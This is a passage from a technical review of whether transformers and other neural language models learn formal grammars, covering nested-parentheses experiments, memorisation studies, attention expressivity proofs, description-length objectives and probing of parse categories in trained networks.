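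Ignoring a valid prefix is correct here, since finished units don't affect what happens inside a new one. After the invalid prefix, the grammar defines no next-token probabilities, so the comparison depends on assuming that the usual ones still apply. The agreement between the curves shows that the prefix had little effect on the transformer's predictions, but the prefixes were only about 20 tokens long, in front of up to 200 opening parentheses. A longer prefix might have had more effect.

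Depth 200 is far deeper than anything the transformer could have been trained on. A string begins with 200 opening parentheses with probability $0.8^{199}$, or about 5 in $10^{20}$. One example would be expected in about $2 \times 10^{19}$ strings, which is tens of billions of times as much text as Allen-Zhu and Li used. A complete unit of that depth also has 401 tokens, so it would not fit in the 256-token window. The test is possible because the 200 opening parentheses fit, but the transformer could not finish the unit. The deepest complete unit that fits has a depth of about 127.

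### The right answer after each context

Schulz and colleagues write that the true next-token distribution is the same for all their test contexts, in both conditions. This is right for a run of opening parentheses, since at any nesting depth the next token is another opening parenthesis with probability 0.8 and an "a" with probability 0.2.

This is wrong for a row of complete units if we take the contexts literally. After (a)(a), the next symbol cannot be an a. The string either ends or starts a new unit, and the chance of a new unit depends on how many units the string already has.

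| Complete units so far | Chance of another unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| very many | approaches 0.84 |

These values come from counting trees. A string has exactly $n$ units with probability $T_n \times 0.7^n \times 0.3^{n-1}$, where $T_n$ is the number of different trees with $n$ units. Each additional unit multiplies the probability of a tree by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The number of trees eventually grows by a factor of nearly 4 with each unit, so the ratio between the probabilities of successive lengths approaches 4 × 0.21 = 0.84.

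The statement is true if each row of shallow units ends with one more opening parenthesis, as in (a)(a)(, because every context in the experiment then ends in an opening parenthesis and the correct probabilities are always 0.8 and 0.2. Schulz and colleagues probably tested contexts of this kind. A good model of the grammar gives almost no probability to an a after a complete unit, so comparing it with a target of 0.2 would have produced a large error in the condition where the transformer did well. They might instead have used the correct, changing probabilities for the shallow rows, in which case only the statement is wrong. The contrast between the two conditions holds either way.

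### What the failure shows

If every context ends in an opening parenthesis, the last token alone determines the right prediction. The best bigram model would therefore score perfectly on this test at any length and depth, even though only about 7 percent of the strings it generates are valid.

So a perfect score would have shown very little. It would not have shown that the transformer counts open parentheses, because the test stops before the model has to use the count, which happens after the a, when it must write the right number of closing parentheses and then stop. A predictor could give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at depth 100 and still close only three parentheses before ending the string.

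The failure is more informative. The correct prediction after an opening parenthesis was the same thousands of times in training and did not depend on anything earlier in the string. The transformer still drifted away from it as the nesting deepened, so some feature of the context that changes with depth must be influencing its prediction. Of the three things that "internalised the rules" might mean, this counts directly against exact probabilities, and it also shows one way the transformer fails to generalise beyond its data. It does not show that the transformer would mismatch its parentheses, since a model can open nested parentheses with the wrong probability and still close every one.

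The severity of the failure is hard to judge because the paper never defines "prediction error". If the transformer gave too little probability to another opening parenthesis and too much to the a, a total variation distance of 0.165 would mean a probability of about 0.64 for the parenthesis instead of 0.8. A KL divergence of 0.165 nats would mean about 0.52. Both are much better than spreading the probability evenly over the five tokens, which would score 0.6 on the first measure and 1.1 on the second. The claim in the paper's introduction that the models "fail sharply" with depth seems too strong for an error of this size. But the error figure alone can't rule out that the lost probability went to closing parentheses, which can never follow an opening one, in which case the transformer would sometimes write invalid strings.

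Like the depth-50 fault described earlier, an error confined to great depths would barely affect the loss. An error of 0.165 nats after every opening parenthesis beyond depth 50 would add only about 0.00001 nats per unit. The same error at every depth would add 0.8 nats per unit, about a third of a unit's entropy, which is too much for a very low loss. The error must therefore be small over the first ten levels or so, where most of the training data lies. Schulz and colleagues compare the rise to "an inverse log curve", which could describe several shapes, so it is unclear at what depth the error becomes large.

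### Rarity alone does not explain the contrast

Training contained almost no deep strings, which could explain why the transformer fails on them. But it contained even fewer long rows of (a). Each (a) requires L1 to become an a immediately, which has a probability of only 0.2, while each further opening parenthesis has a probability of 0.8. The table compares the two kinds of context at equal lengths, with a final opening parenthesis after each row of (a).

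| Length of context | Probability that a string begins with this row of shallow units | Probability that a string begins with this many opening parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens (2 units) | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| 31 tokens (10 units) | 0.0000000008 | 0.0012 |
| 199 tokens (66 units) | less than 1 in $10^{53}$ | about 6 in $10^{20}$ |

A training set of a million strings would contain more than a thousand that begin with 31 opening parentheses, but almost certainly none that begin with ten shallow units and another opening parenthesis. So at any given length, the transformer did better on the kind of context that was less likely to appear in its training data.

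The long row of (a) units is new only as a whole. The unit (a) is the most common in the language, and about a third of all strings contain a boundary between two units, so a learner that recombines familiar pieces can handle such a row at any length. In a run of 200 opening parentheses, the only familiar pieces are very short, and a learner would have to treat all depths alike. The probability of a string is therefore a poor guide to how far it takes a model beyond its training data.

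### Rare sentences in English-like text

LeBrun and colleagues used English-like text generated by a GPT-2 model as their artificial language. They found larger errors on rarer strings and also tracked these errors through training.

After about five passes through a million training sentences, one GPT-2 model assigned those sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, whether they were common or rare. But it kept underestimating the probabilities of new sentences, and the difference between common and rare ones stayed about the same for the rest of training. Anyone who checked only the training sentences would have concluded that the model had learned the language's true probabilities.

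LeBrun and colleagues also trained models on a new batch of 500,000 sentences in each of 60 rounds, for a total of 30 million. With more data, the errors fell at first and then levelled off, faster for transformers than for an LSTM. Repetition can't explain the levelling off, since the models kept receiving new sentences.

Because probabilities sum to one, a model that underestimates some valid sentences must overestimate other strings. The models had not overestimated the most common sentences, so LeBrun and colleagues tested damaged ones. They made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token each time, which produced 15 million strings. The model's estimates were roughly right after a few changes and much too high after many. It had spread its probability too evenly, giving too little to rare valid sentences and too much to strings that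 hardly resemble the language. The underestimation was worse for languages with lower entropy, in which the next token is easier to predict.

Two features of the method limit what this implies for grammars. First, the error on a sentence is the sum of the errors on its tokens, and long sentences are usually rarer than short ones. Rare sentences would therefore have larger errors even if the model predicted every token equally well, and the error would grow roughly linearly as log-probability fell. LeBrun and colleagues found a curve instead, which suggests that length is only part of the explanation. Second, a GPT-2 model gives every string some probability, so no string in this language is strictly invalid. The "ill-formed" strings are only strings that were randomly changed many times, and a few of them may be acceptable sentences. With a PCFG, one could measure exactly how much probability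 a model gives to invalid strings.

### Two million numbers in words

*Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, a 2026 conference paper by Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, uses a language with clear rules for validity. Its strings are the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. "Three hundred and one thousand and forty" is valid, but "three hundred one thousand and forty" is not, because it lacks an "and". The researchers could choose the probability of each number and then compare a model's probabilities with the true ones.

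They trained a GPT-2-like transformer with 6.3 million parameters on a 10 percent sample of the numbers. Less than 1 percent of the numbers it generated were malformed. Training on a larger share of the language for the same number of steps made little difference, and several passes through the data did not remove the errors entirely. When every number was equally likely, the model's probabilities were very close to the true ones, with an estimated KL divergence of 0.0038. Most of the language was missing from the training sample, so the model could not have achieved this by memorizing the sample.

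How well the model did with other distributions depended on whether a number's probability could be determined from just one or two of its words. In one test, the probability rose and fell in a wave that repeated every 10 numbers, so a number's place in the wave can be determined from its last word or two. For example, "one hundred and twelve" and "one hundred and thirty two" are at the same point. The model learned this pattern, with an estimated divergence of 0.0070. In another test, the wave repeated every 3 numbers, so the probability depended on the remainder after division by 3. Finding that remainder requires combining information from the whole number. The model gave the numbers almost equal probabilities, with an estimated divergence of 0.7323.

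The smaller of these figures are more trustworthy than the larger ones, because Ranga and colleagues estimated the divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the true and the model's probabilities, which is accurate only when the two distributions are close. For a bell-shaped (binomial) distribution centred on a million, they report a final divergence of 24.9, although their plots show a good fit. A model that gave every number the same probability would have a true divergence of only about 6.5 nats from that distribution. On the waves, a uniform model would score about 0.2 by their estimator, so the trained model seems to have done somewhat worse than uniform on the wave of period 3.

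The numbers the model underrated were among the most common in the language, so this failure is not about rare strings. But it would be almost as hard to see in the loss as a failure on rare strings. The entropy of the language here is about 14.2 nats per number, and a flat model's loss is about 0.3 nats higher, so a model can miss the whole pattern and still have a loss only 2 percent above the minimum.

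Ranga and colleagues also found that, although all numbers were equally likely, the model gave far too much probability to "one" and, to a lesser degree, to the other numbers up to ten, the multiples of ten, and "one hundred". These are the numbers whose words occur most often inside longer numbers. The bias appeared even in a model trained on every number in the language.

Counting the numbers by first word suggests a reason. About 55 percent of them, or 1.1 million, begin with "one", mostly because they lie between one and two million. Only one of these ends after its first word. The model must therefore learn to give the end marker a probability of about 0.0000009 after an initial "one", even though the marker often follows "one" elsewhere, as in "twenty one". If it gives 0.00001 instead, it overrates the number "one" by a factor of 11, but its average loss rises by less than 0.00001 nats.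 Whether the model overrates or underrates a string depends on which fragments are frequent, since all the strings here have the same true probability.

### Seen and unseen strings of equal probability

In most of these experiments, the unseen strings are also deeper, longer or rarer than the seen ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott removed these differences in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (September 2026). Their language has 60 tokens, divided into six categories of ten. Each string has one token from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a token from category U at either the beginning or the end. All two million strings are equally likely.

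Half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences were used for training, and 5,000 others were kept for testing. A model that has learned only the grammar needs $\log_2(2{,}000{,}000)$, or 20.93 bits, for every string, whether or not it was in the training set. A model that has learned nothing assigns equal probability to all 60 tokens at every position and needs 35.44 bits. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for the training strings, it must have stored information about which strings it was trained on.

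Wang and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes for a million steps each, or about 128 passes through the training data. Early in training, all three behaved as if they were learning the grammar. The bits they needed for seen and unseen strings fell together towards 20.93, then diverged, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of seen strings to which the model assigned a higher probability than to a typical unseen string. A model that did not distinguish seen from unseen strings would score 50 percent.

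| Transformer | Later in training | Seen strings preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 numbers per token | both kinds stay close to 20.93 bits | slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 numbers per token | seen strings fall below, unseen strings rise above | about 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 numbers per token | the same, much more strongly | nearly 100% |

The same pattern appeared in all three repetitions, which used different training samples and starting parameters. In the largest transformer, a string's presence in the training data came to matter as much as its validity, although seen and unseen strings are equally valid under the grammar. Every unseen string here has familiar tokens in familiar positions, so its structure is not new.

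This memorisation lowers training loss surprisingly little. The training set contains a million distinct strings, so a model that memorised it perfectly would still have an average loss of $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 19.93 bits per string, only one bit less than the grammar alone requires. On unseen strings, a model's loss can be arbitrarily high. Measuring loss on fresh strings would reveal this, because half of the strings in the language are missing from the training set. The test is weaker for Nested Parentheses, because most of its fresh strings also appear in a large training set.

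In a separate experiment with pairs of tokens, Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall. Any of 50 tokens in one category could precede any of 50 in another, and the training data included about 80 percent of the possible pairs. After about 1,000 steps, a four-layer transformer gave nearly all its probability to the right category on the held-out pairs. With much longer training, it lost some of this ability, and a larger transformer lost more.

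Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Morris and colleagues, that language models memorise first and generalise only when their memory is full. Early training supports them, since the models generalised long before they memorised. But Morris and colleagues' estimate that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter helps explain what came later. To record which ABCDE sequences are in the training set, a model has to store 100,000 yes-or-no facts, or about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the three transformers could store roughly 7,000, 100,000 and 750,000 bits, so the smallest has far too little room, the middle one has just about enough, and the largest has plenty. This is a rough calculation, because Morris and colleagues did not measure models as small as the first two, but it matches the order in which the transformers began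 to favour the strings they had seen. Ranking the transformers by training loss would put the largest first, the reverse of their ranking on unseen strings.

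## Why can a model handle long strings but not deeply nested ones?

When Schulz and colleagues trained a transformer on Nested Parentheses, its error stayed low as rows of shallow units grew longer, but not as the nesting deepened. Researchers have proposed several explanations for failures like this, and more than one can be true. The architecture may be unable to represent the rule, or training may not reach the weights that represent it. The training objective may not favor those weights, or the data may contain too little nesting.

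### Limits on what attention can represent

A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens it can access, with weights that depend on the tokens and their positions. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes two limits on attention that Michael Hahn proved in 2020.

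Two results concern Dyck languages, which contain every correctly nested string of brackets, however long or deep. A transformer with hard attention, an idealisation in which each head puts all its weight on one token, cannot recognise any Dyck language, even one with a single kind of bracket. A transformer with ordinary soft attention cannot reach a perfect loss on a Dyck language if there is a fixed limit on how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input.

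Soft attention dilutes each token's influence. If 400 tokens share a head's attention about equally, changing one moves the average by about 1/400. But a single parenthesis decides whether a string is complete. As strings get longer, the network has to draw the same sharp distinction from a smaller difference, and because its sensitivity is limited, its output must eventually become uncertain.

Dilution can't explain the result of Schulz and colleagues. The proofs are about strings of unlimited length, but the transformer in their study reads at most 256 tokens. Dilution also depends on length, so it should affect counting in a long row of shallow units about as much as in a deeply nested string of the same length. More importantly, their test didn't require counting. Even a bigram model would pass it, and a transformer can represent the right answer at any depth by giving earlier tokens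 no influence. Dilution might still cause mistakes in closing the parentheses, which the test didn't measure.

### Hand-built networks for limited depth

Yao and colleagues showed that transformers can handle Dyck languages once nesting has a maximum depth $D$. They gave two explicit designs.

One network has $D+1$ layers of hard attention and checks whether a complete string is valid. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. Brackets that form a pair count as matched, and later layers skip them. In (((a))), the innermost pair matches in the first layer, the next pair in the second and the outermost in the third. A final layer checks that no bracket is left over or mismatched.

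The other design predicts the next token and needs only two layers, whatever $D$ is. In the first layer, each position averages over all the tokens so far, counting an opening bracket as +1 and a closing one as −1. This gives the current depth divided by the number of tokens. After ((a), for example, the average is 1/4. The rest of the layer converts this number into a two-dimensional vector whose direction depends only on the depth. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. That is the innermost bracket still open, so it determines which kind of closing bracket may come next.

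Both designs assume that position $i$ in a string of length $n$ enters the network as the fraction $i/n$, and that the network's arithmetic becomes more precise as strings get longer. The two-layer design must also distinguish neighbouring depths by their directions. For a depth limit of $D$, the guaranteed gap in similarity between two depths is $1/(10D^2)$, which is 1/1,000 for a limit of 10 and 1/400,000 for a limit of 200. So a correct network exists for every limit, but the margin for error shrinks as the limit grows.

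A network succeeds here if it assigns every valid next token at least some fixed probability and every invalid token less than that. It could succeed and still nest with probability 0.7 when the grammar's probability is 0.8.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design for grammars with more varied rules than matching brackets. Each transformer layer replaces groups of symbols with the nonterminal that produced them, so the network works up the parse tree one level at a time. Further layers then determine which words can come next. For a grammar with 50 levels, the design has 50 transformer layers followed by 257 simpler layers without attention.

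The theorem depends on many assumptions. Every parse tree must have the same height, and all the rules for a nonterminal must produce the same number of symbols. L1 breaks this second condition because one of its rules produces three symbols and the other produces one. The attention weights must depend only on position, with a separate head for each possible tree shape. The theorem also excludes recursive grammars, so it covers Nested Parentheses only after someone imposes a depth limit and rewrites the rules to fit.

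Designs like these prove only that suitable weights exist. A smaller network might also work, and training might never produce such weights.

### Does training reach a correct solution?

Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a two-layer, two-head transformer like theirs could, with the right weights, model the grammar correctly, at least up to a very large nesting depth. If so, the problem would be that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, doesn't find those weights. They compare this to parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which neural networks can represent but often fail to learn.

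Yao and colleagues' two-layer design makes the conjecture plausible, although it uses a different position encoding and doesn't have to produce the correct probabilities. Schulz and colleagues do not present such weights.

Experiments on other formal languages also show a gap between what networks can represent and what they learn. In 2022, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Transformers and other architectures did not fully generalise on tasks above the lowest level. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2025), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues objected that these networks turned one string into another, whereas the hierarchy is about accepting or rejecting strings. They built a benchmark, FLaRe, to test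 recognition directly.

For each of FLaRe's 18 languages, Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. One language has two kinds of bracket nested at most three deep, and Yao and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognise it. The best of 40 transformers scored 82 percent, compared with 100 percent for the best simple recurrent network and 98 percent for the best LSTM. Half the test strings are valid, and about a quarter are invalid random sequences that are easy to reject. A network that rejected only those random sequences would score about 75 percent, so the transformer's 82 percent is less impressive than it looks.

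The brackets in this test nest no deeper than in training, so the test shows a failure on longer strings. Another FLaRe language is closer to pure nesting. Its strings are a sequence of 0s and 1s, a marker, and the same sequence reversed, so every extra pair of symbols adds a level. The best transformer scored 87 percent on it, and the best networks of the other two types scored 95 percent. But depth and length grow together in this language, so the result can't show which caused the errors.

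We also can't tell why a training run failed from the failure alone. If the correct weights have a lower training loss than the weights training reached, the optimizer failed to find them. If they don't, even a perfect optimizer would not help.

### A correct network with no advantage in training loss

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) made this comparison for strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Its grammar adds another a on the left and b on the right with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, so each pair adds a level of nesting.

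Researchers built a small LSTM by hand that is correct for strings of any length. It has a memory value that rises by one for each a and falls by one for each b. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and picked the one with the lowest loss on validation strings. The selected LSTM was trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It was correct up to 72 a's, but after that it began to end strings one b too early. On strings of up to 1,500 a's, it got 77 percent of the predictable tokens right.

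The table compares the two networks and the best one trained without early stopping, which means halting training when the validation loss stops improving. Each score is the lowest in a small region of weights around the network, and lower is better. The L1 and L2 penalties are standard ways to discourage large weights. L1 sums the weights' absolute values, and L2 sums their squares.

| Training objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network | Best without early stopping |
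|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Loss plus L1 penalty | 250 | 17 | 19 |
| Loss plus L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42 | 58 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The network trained without early stopping has the lowest loss, but it got only 65 percent of the predictable tokens right. The penalties are much higher for the hand-built network than for the trained ones because it needs some very large weights to keep its count exact. Only description length ranks the correct, hand-built network first.

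The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the hypothesis and then the data using that hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is the network. Lan and colleagues wrote each weight as a fraction and encoded its two whole numbers in binary. In their code, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.537, or 537/1000, takes 43. The L2 penalty is instead larger for the first weight, at about 16,000, than for the second, at about 0.3. Description length measures how much information a weight contains, so it penalises the finely adjusted values that a network can use to fit accidents of its training sample.

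Lan and colleagues checked only random two-dimensional slices of weight space, so better or worse solutions may exist elsewhere. Description length is also hard to minimize with gradient descent, because it changes in jumps rather than smoothly as the weights change. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had used an evolutionary search instead. For several languages, including the one with a's and b's, they proved that the resulting networks were correct for every possible input.

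*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) lists earlier results for comparison. With one kind of bracket, the minimum description length (MDL) network learned from 500 strings of at most 16 symbols and is correct at any length. An LSTM with an ordinary loss was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, and its success was shown only up to length 100. The MDL networks did not generalise in some of the benchmark's other cases, possibly because the search missed the best solution.

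The ordinary loss is not biased against correct rules, since exactly the right probabilities always give the lowest loss on average over the whole grammar. The network trained without early stopping had a lower loss than the hand-built one only because Lan and colleagues computed the loss on a limited sample, and a network can fit the chance patterns in such a sample. With unlimited fresh strings, the correct network would have the lower loss, but perhaps by a tiny margin. In Nested Parentheses, a one-bit error on every token beyond depth 50 adds only 0.00014 bits per unit to the loss, and a penalty on large weights could easily outweigh that. Schulz and colleagues used fairly strong weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty.

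### Training data with little nesting

The clearest evidence that data matter comes from *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026), which trained an unusual network called a neural cellular automaton. It is a grid of cells that all update repeatedly by the same learned rule, each using only the cells around it. Every cell corresponds to a pair of tokens in the input. Wei trained the rule, which has 18,658 parameters, so that one corner cell would indicate whether an arithmetic expression such as id + id × id was valid.

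The training expressions had at most 12 tokens. The automaton remained 100 percent accurate on expressions of 1,000 tokens, but it failed on pure nesting from depth 2 onwards, starting with the five-token expression ((id)).

Wei blames the training distribution. Few valid expressions that fit into 12 tokens have parentheses inside parentheses. To test this, Wei changed the training data so that about 30 percent of the examples were nested two to four deep, and left the architecture unchanged. The automaton then handled pure nesting up to depth 10, well beyond the deepest examples in its training data.

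A transformer with about 166,000 parameters behaved in much the same way. After ordinary training, it scored 100 percent on flat expressions of 1,000 tokens and 0 percent on ((id)). With the extra nested examples, it handled pure nesting up to depth 7, according to Wei's text, but the title of the accompanying plot says that both versions fail from depth 2. Its accuracy on expressions of 1,000 tokens also fell to 75 percent. The automaton got worse at long expressions too. Since the trade-off affected both architectures, Wei suspects that it comes from the training procedure.

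The perfect score at 1,000 tokens is weaker evidence that the model learned syntax than Wei suggests, because the valid test expressions were all flat. Wei describes the score as beyond any finite-state machine (a machine with a fixed amount of memory), but such a machine can check that a flat expression of any length alternates correctly between operands and operators.

Guessing would score about 50 percent on ((id)), so the transformer, which scored 0, must have rejected it consistently. Two opening parentheses in a row were rare in valid training expressions but could occur in invalid ones, some of which Wei made by mismatching parentheses. A network could therefore have learned to treat them as a sign of an invalid expression. Wei doesn't test this, but it would explain why a modest number of nested examples made such a difference.

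Lack of data is a plausible explanation for errors at depth 50 or 100, but the transformer that Schulz and colleagues trained had plenty of examples showing that parentheses can nest, since 80 percent of units in the Nested Parentheses training data reach depth 2. It failed to apply the same probabilities at depths that were rare or absent in that data.

### Position encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers usually add information about each token's position. Schulz and colleagues used learned encodings, in which each of the 256 positions has its own list of numbers that training adjusts. This complicates their comparison, because the tokens in a run of opening parentheses are identical. As the run gets longer, only two things change, the position encodings and the shrinking share of attention that goes to whatever came before the run. The transformer's growing error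 must come through one of these.

The error stayed low on rows of shallow units, which use the same positions, so the position encodings can't be the whole problem. But a row looks more like the training data. In training, an opening parenthesis at position 150 almost always follows a long stretch of ordinary units, whereas in the deep test it follows 149 other opening parentheses. The transformer may have failed because that combination of position and preceding text was unfamiliar, and it may not represent depth at all.

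Yao and colleagues found that the choice of position encoding can affect how well transformers handle strings longer than those in training. They trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens with eight kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and measured how often the models predicted closing brackets correctly. With at least two layers, learned encodings, the common sine-and-cosine encodings and a single number proportional to the position all gave near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but only the single number did so on strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens. On ordinary English text, it did slightly worse than learned encodings. Butoi and colleagues used sine-and-cosine encodings, which may have contributed to the failure on FLaRe's shallow brackets. Neither experiment tested nesting deeper than in training.

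Bernardy, Ek and Maraev (2021), in *Can the Transformer Learn Nested Recursion with Symbol Masking?*, tested deeper nesting while keeping the length fixed. All their strings have ten pairs of brackets of five kinds, so no position in the test is new. Their transformers learned to fill in hidden brackets using the text on both sides. In the test, the researchers hid a closing bracket and everything after it, and the model had to name the bracket's kind. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

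In one experiment, matching brackets were close together in training and up to twice as far apart in the test, and the best configuration averaged 84 percent. In another experiment, training strings were nested three deep and test strings nine deep, and the average was 67 percent. The two tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but the second shows that depth can cause errors even when length stays the same.

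Accuracy in the first experiment was lowest at intermediate distances and recovered at the longest ones, where the closing bracket comes near the end and little of the string is hidden. Bernardy and colleagues infer that the models were partly counting. If only the last bracket is missing, a model could identify its kind by finding which kind has more opening brackets than closing ones, without tracking nesting order. When more of the string is hidden, several kinds may still have open brackets, and counting alone can't determine which must close next.

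### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change to the experiment should help. Researchers have tried several of these changes, but on different languages and networks.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| More deeply nested training examples | The data contain too little nesting | Wei: nesting improved to depth 7 or 10, but accuracy on long expressions fell |
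| A different position encoding | The encoding causes the errors | Yao and colleagues: one encoding fixed the failure on longer strings, with no test at greater depths |
| Description length as the objective | The usual objective gives correct weights no advantage | Lan and colleagues: some recurrent networks became correct for all inputs, with no transformers in the test |
| Comparing trained weights with correct ones | Training misses a better solution | Lan and colleagues: a correct LSTM had no advantage in training loss |

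Adding deep examples to the training data for Nested Parentheses would skew the probabilities the model has to learn, because it would learn that nesting has a probability above 0.8. Wei's task doesn't have this problem, since the networks only had to classify expressions as valid or invalid, and extra examples don't change which expressions are valid. For Nested Parentheses, one could instead raise the probability of the nesting rule to 0.95 for both training and testing. If the depth at which errors become large then increased in step with the depth of the training data, lack of data would be the likely cause. If that depth stayed the same, the encoding or the architecture would be more suspect.

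To control for position, one could put rows of different lengths, made of shallow units, before a run of opening parentheses, so that the same depth occurs at many positions. These prefixes would have to be much longer than the ones Schulz and colleagues tried. Repeating the test without position encodings, or with encodings based on relative distance, would show how much of the error depends on the position encodings.

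The conjecture about gradient descent could also be tested directly, though none of these papers reports doing so for a transformer. The test would be to construct correct weights for a two-layer transformer on this grammar, measure their loss on fresh strings, and continue training from there without weight decay. If the weights stayed correct and had a lower loss than those of a normally trained model, ordinary training must have missed a better solution. If they drifted towards a model that fails on deeply nested strings, the signal from the training data would be too weak even to preserve the rule.

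## What does the inside of a low-loss model show?

Different computations can produce the same probabilities, so tests of a model's output can't show whether its computation matches the grammar. Researchers have looked instead at the activations and attention patterns of trained networks, and have sometimes altered them to see what stops working. The strongest case for rule learning comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose transformers came very close to the entropy floor on grammars that are hard to parse even for someone who has the rules.

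### Grammars without a parsing shortcut

The hard grammars have seven levels. The root is at the top, the tokens 1, 2 and 3 are at the bottom, and each of the five levels in between has three nonterminals of its own. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down.

With so few symbols, short sequences are ambiguous. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example grammar, the tokens 3 3 1 can form a single nonterminal, but 3 3 can also be a complete nonterminal, with the 1 beginning the next. Parentheses don't have this problem, because an opening parenthesis directly followed by a closing one always forms a pair.

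Allen-Zhu and Li gave the trained networks the first 50 tokens of new strings, let them sample the rest, and used a parser to check whether each whole string was valid. The hardest grammar has roughly $10^{80}$ valid strings among more than $10^{140}$ possible strings of similar length, so a random continuation would almost never be valid, but most of the networks' completions were. Small networks failed this test, even at sizes that were enough for a grammar derived from English.

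Valid completions could still come from memorised strings. Allen-Zhu and Li checked for this using the birthday paradox. If 20,000 random samples contain no repeats, they probably come from a pool on the order of 20,000², or 400 million, or larger. Allen-Zhu and Li found this much variety even when they compared only the sequences of symbols at an intermediate level of the generated strings. An 86-million-parameter network could store only about 1.2 million strings from the hardest grammar at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, and 20,000 random draws from those strings would contain about 170 repeated pairs.

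### Reading the grammar's categories from activations

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes on the last layer's activations to predict, for each token, the nonterminal above it at every level of the parse tree. The table gives results for the hardest grammar, with the excess loss averaged over token positions.

| Network | Excess loss per token | Probe accuracy, middle level | Probe accuracy, level below the root |
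|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with its original position encoding | 0.00455 | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| Attention based on relative positions | 0.00043 | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Rotary positions | 0.00060 | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Attention based on distance alone | 0.00093 | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 0.00112 | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in hidden tokens | – | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | – | 44.6% | 68.6% |

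(Rotary encoding rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so attention depends on the distance between tokens.)

The untrained network is an important baseline because a string's tokens contain all the information needed to parse it, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the parsing itself. The untrained network scores high near the root, probably because position alone is a good clue there. In the printed example, three of the root's four rules begin with the same nonterminal. The trained networks score 94 percent at that level, but their lead over the untrained network is smaller there than at the middle level, where it is about 50 percentage points.

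This probe can combine activations from the whole string, including later tokens. A narrower probe, which used only the activations at or right next to the last token of a constituent (a stretch of tokens that comes from one nonterminal), could also identify the nonterminal accurately. This suggests that the network works out a constituent's category about as soon as the constituent ends. DeBERTa did not store the higher categories in this way. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it has little need for them because it can usually fill in a hidden token from the 20 or so tokens around it.

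The categories also appeared in order during training, lowest level first. After 2,500 of the 100,000 steps, the probe could read the lowest level of nonterminals from GPT-2 with 99.5 percent accuracy, but on the two highest levels it did no better than with an untrained network, and its accuracy there improved only gradually.

### Attention that resembles dynamic programming

Dynamic programming, the table-filling method used to compute prefix probabilities, is also the standard way to parse such strings. Suppose a rule replaces A with B C. If the table shows that tokens 1 to 10 can form B and tokens 11 to 25 can form C, the program records that tokens 1 to 25 can form A.

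A transformer that worked like this would need to store the entries and combine them. The probes suggest that it could store each entry at the last token of its constituent. If B ends at token 10 and the next constituent, C, ends at token 25, then token 25 has to attend to token 10 to combine their entries.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this pattern in the attention weights. Most of the attention depended on the distance between tokens, so they subtracted the average for each distance. The remaining attention favoured tokens at the ends of constituents, and these tokens attended most strongly to the nearest other ends. Nandakumar and colleagues note that attention in their hand-built transformer gathers information in a similar way. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, though they say identifying the exact version is nearly impossible, because a program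 can fill in the table in exponentially many orders.

One of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks complicates this conclusion because its attention is fixed, so it can't direct attention to the ends of constituents. Each head averages over the last 1, 3, 7 or more tokens, up to 255, whatever the tokens are. Yet the network's excess loss was about a quarter of the original GPT-2's, and its activations encoded the categories at least as clearly. A network therefore doesn't need to attend to constituent boundaries to have a low loss or readable categories, although the two networks with the lowest loss could direct their attention. The comparison is a little uncertain because the fixed-attention network was wider and Allen-Zhu and Li trained each configuration only once.

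They also didn't report changing a stored category to see whether the predictions changed to match. Their evidence shows that the network has the information a parser would need and often moves it as a parser would, but not that the predictions depend on that information or on how it moves.

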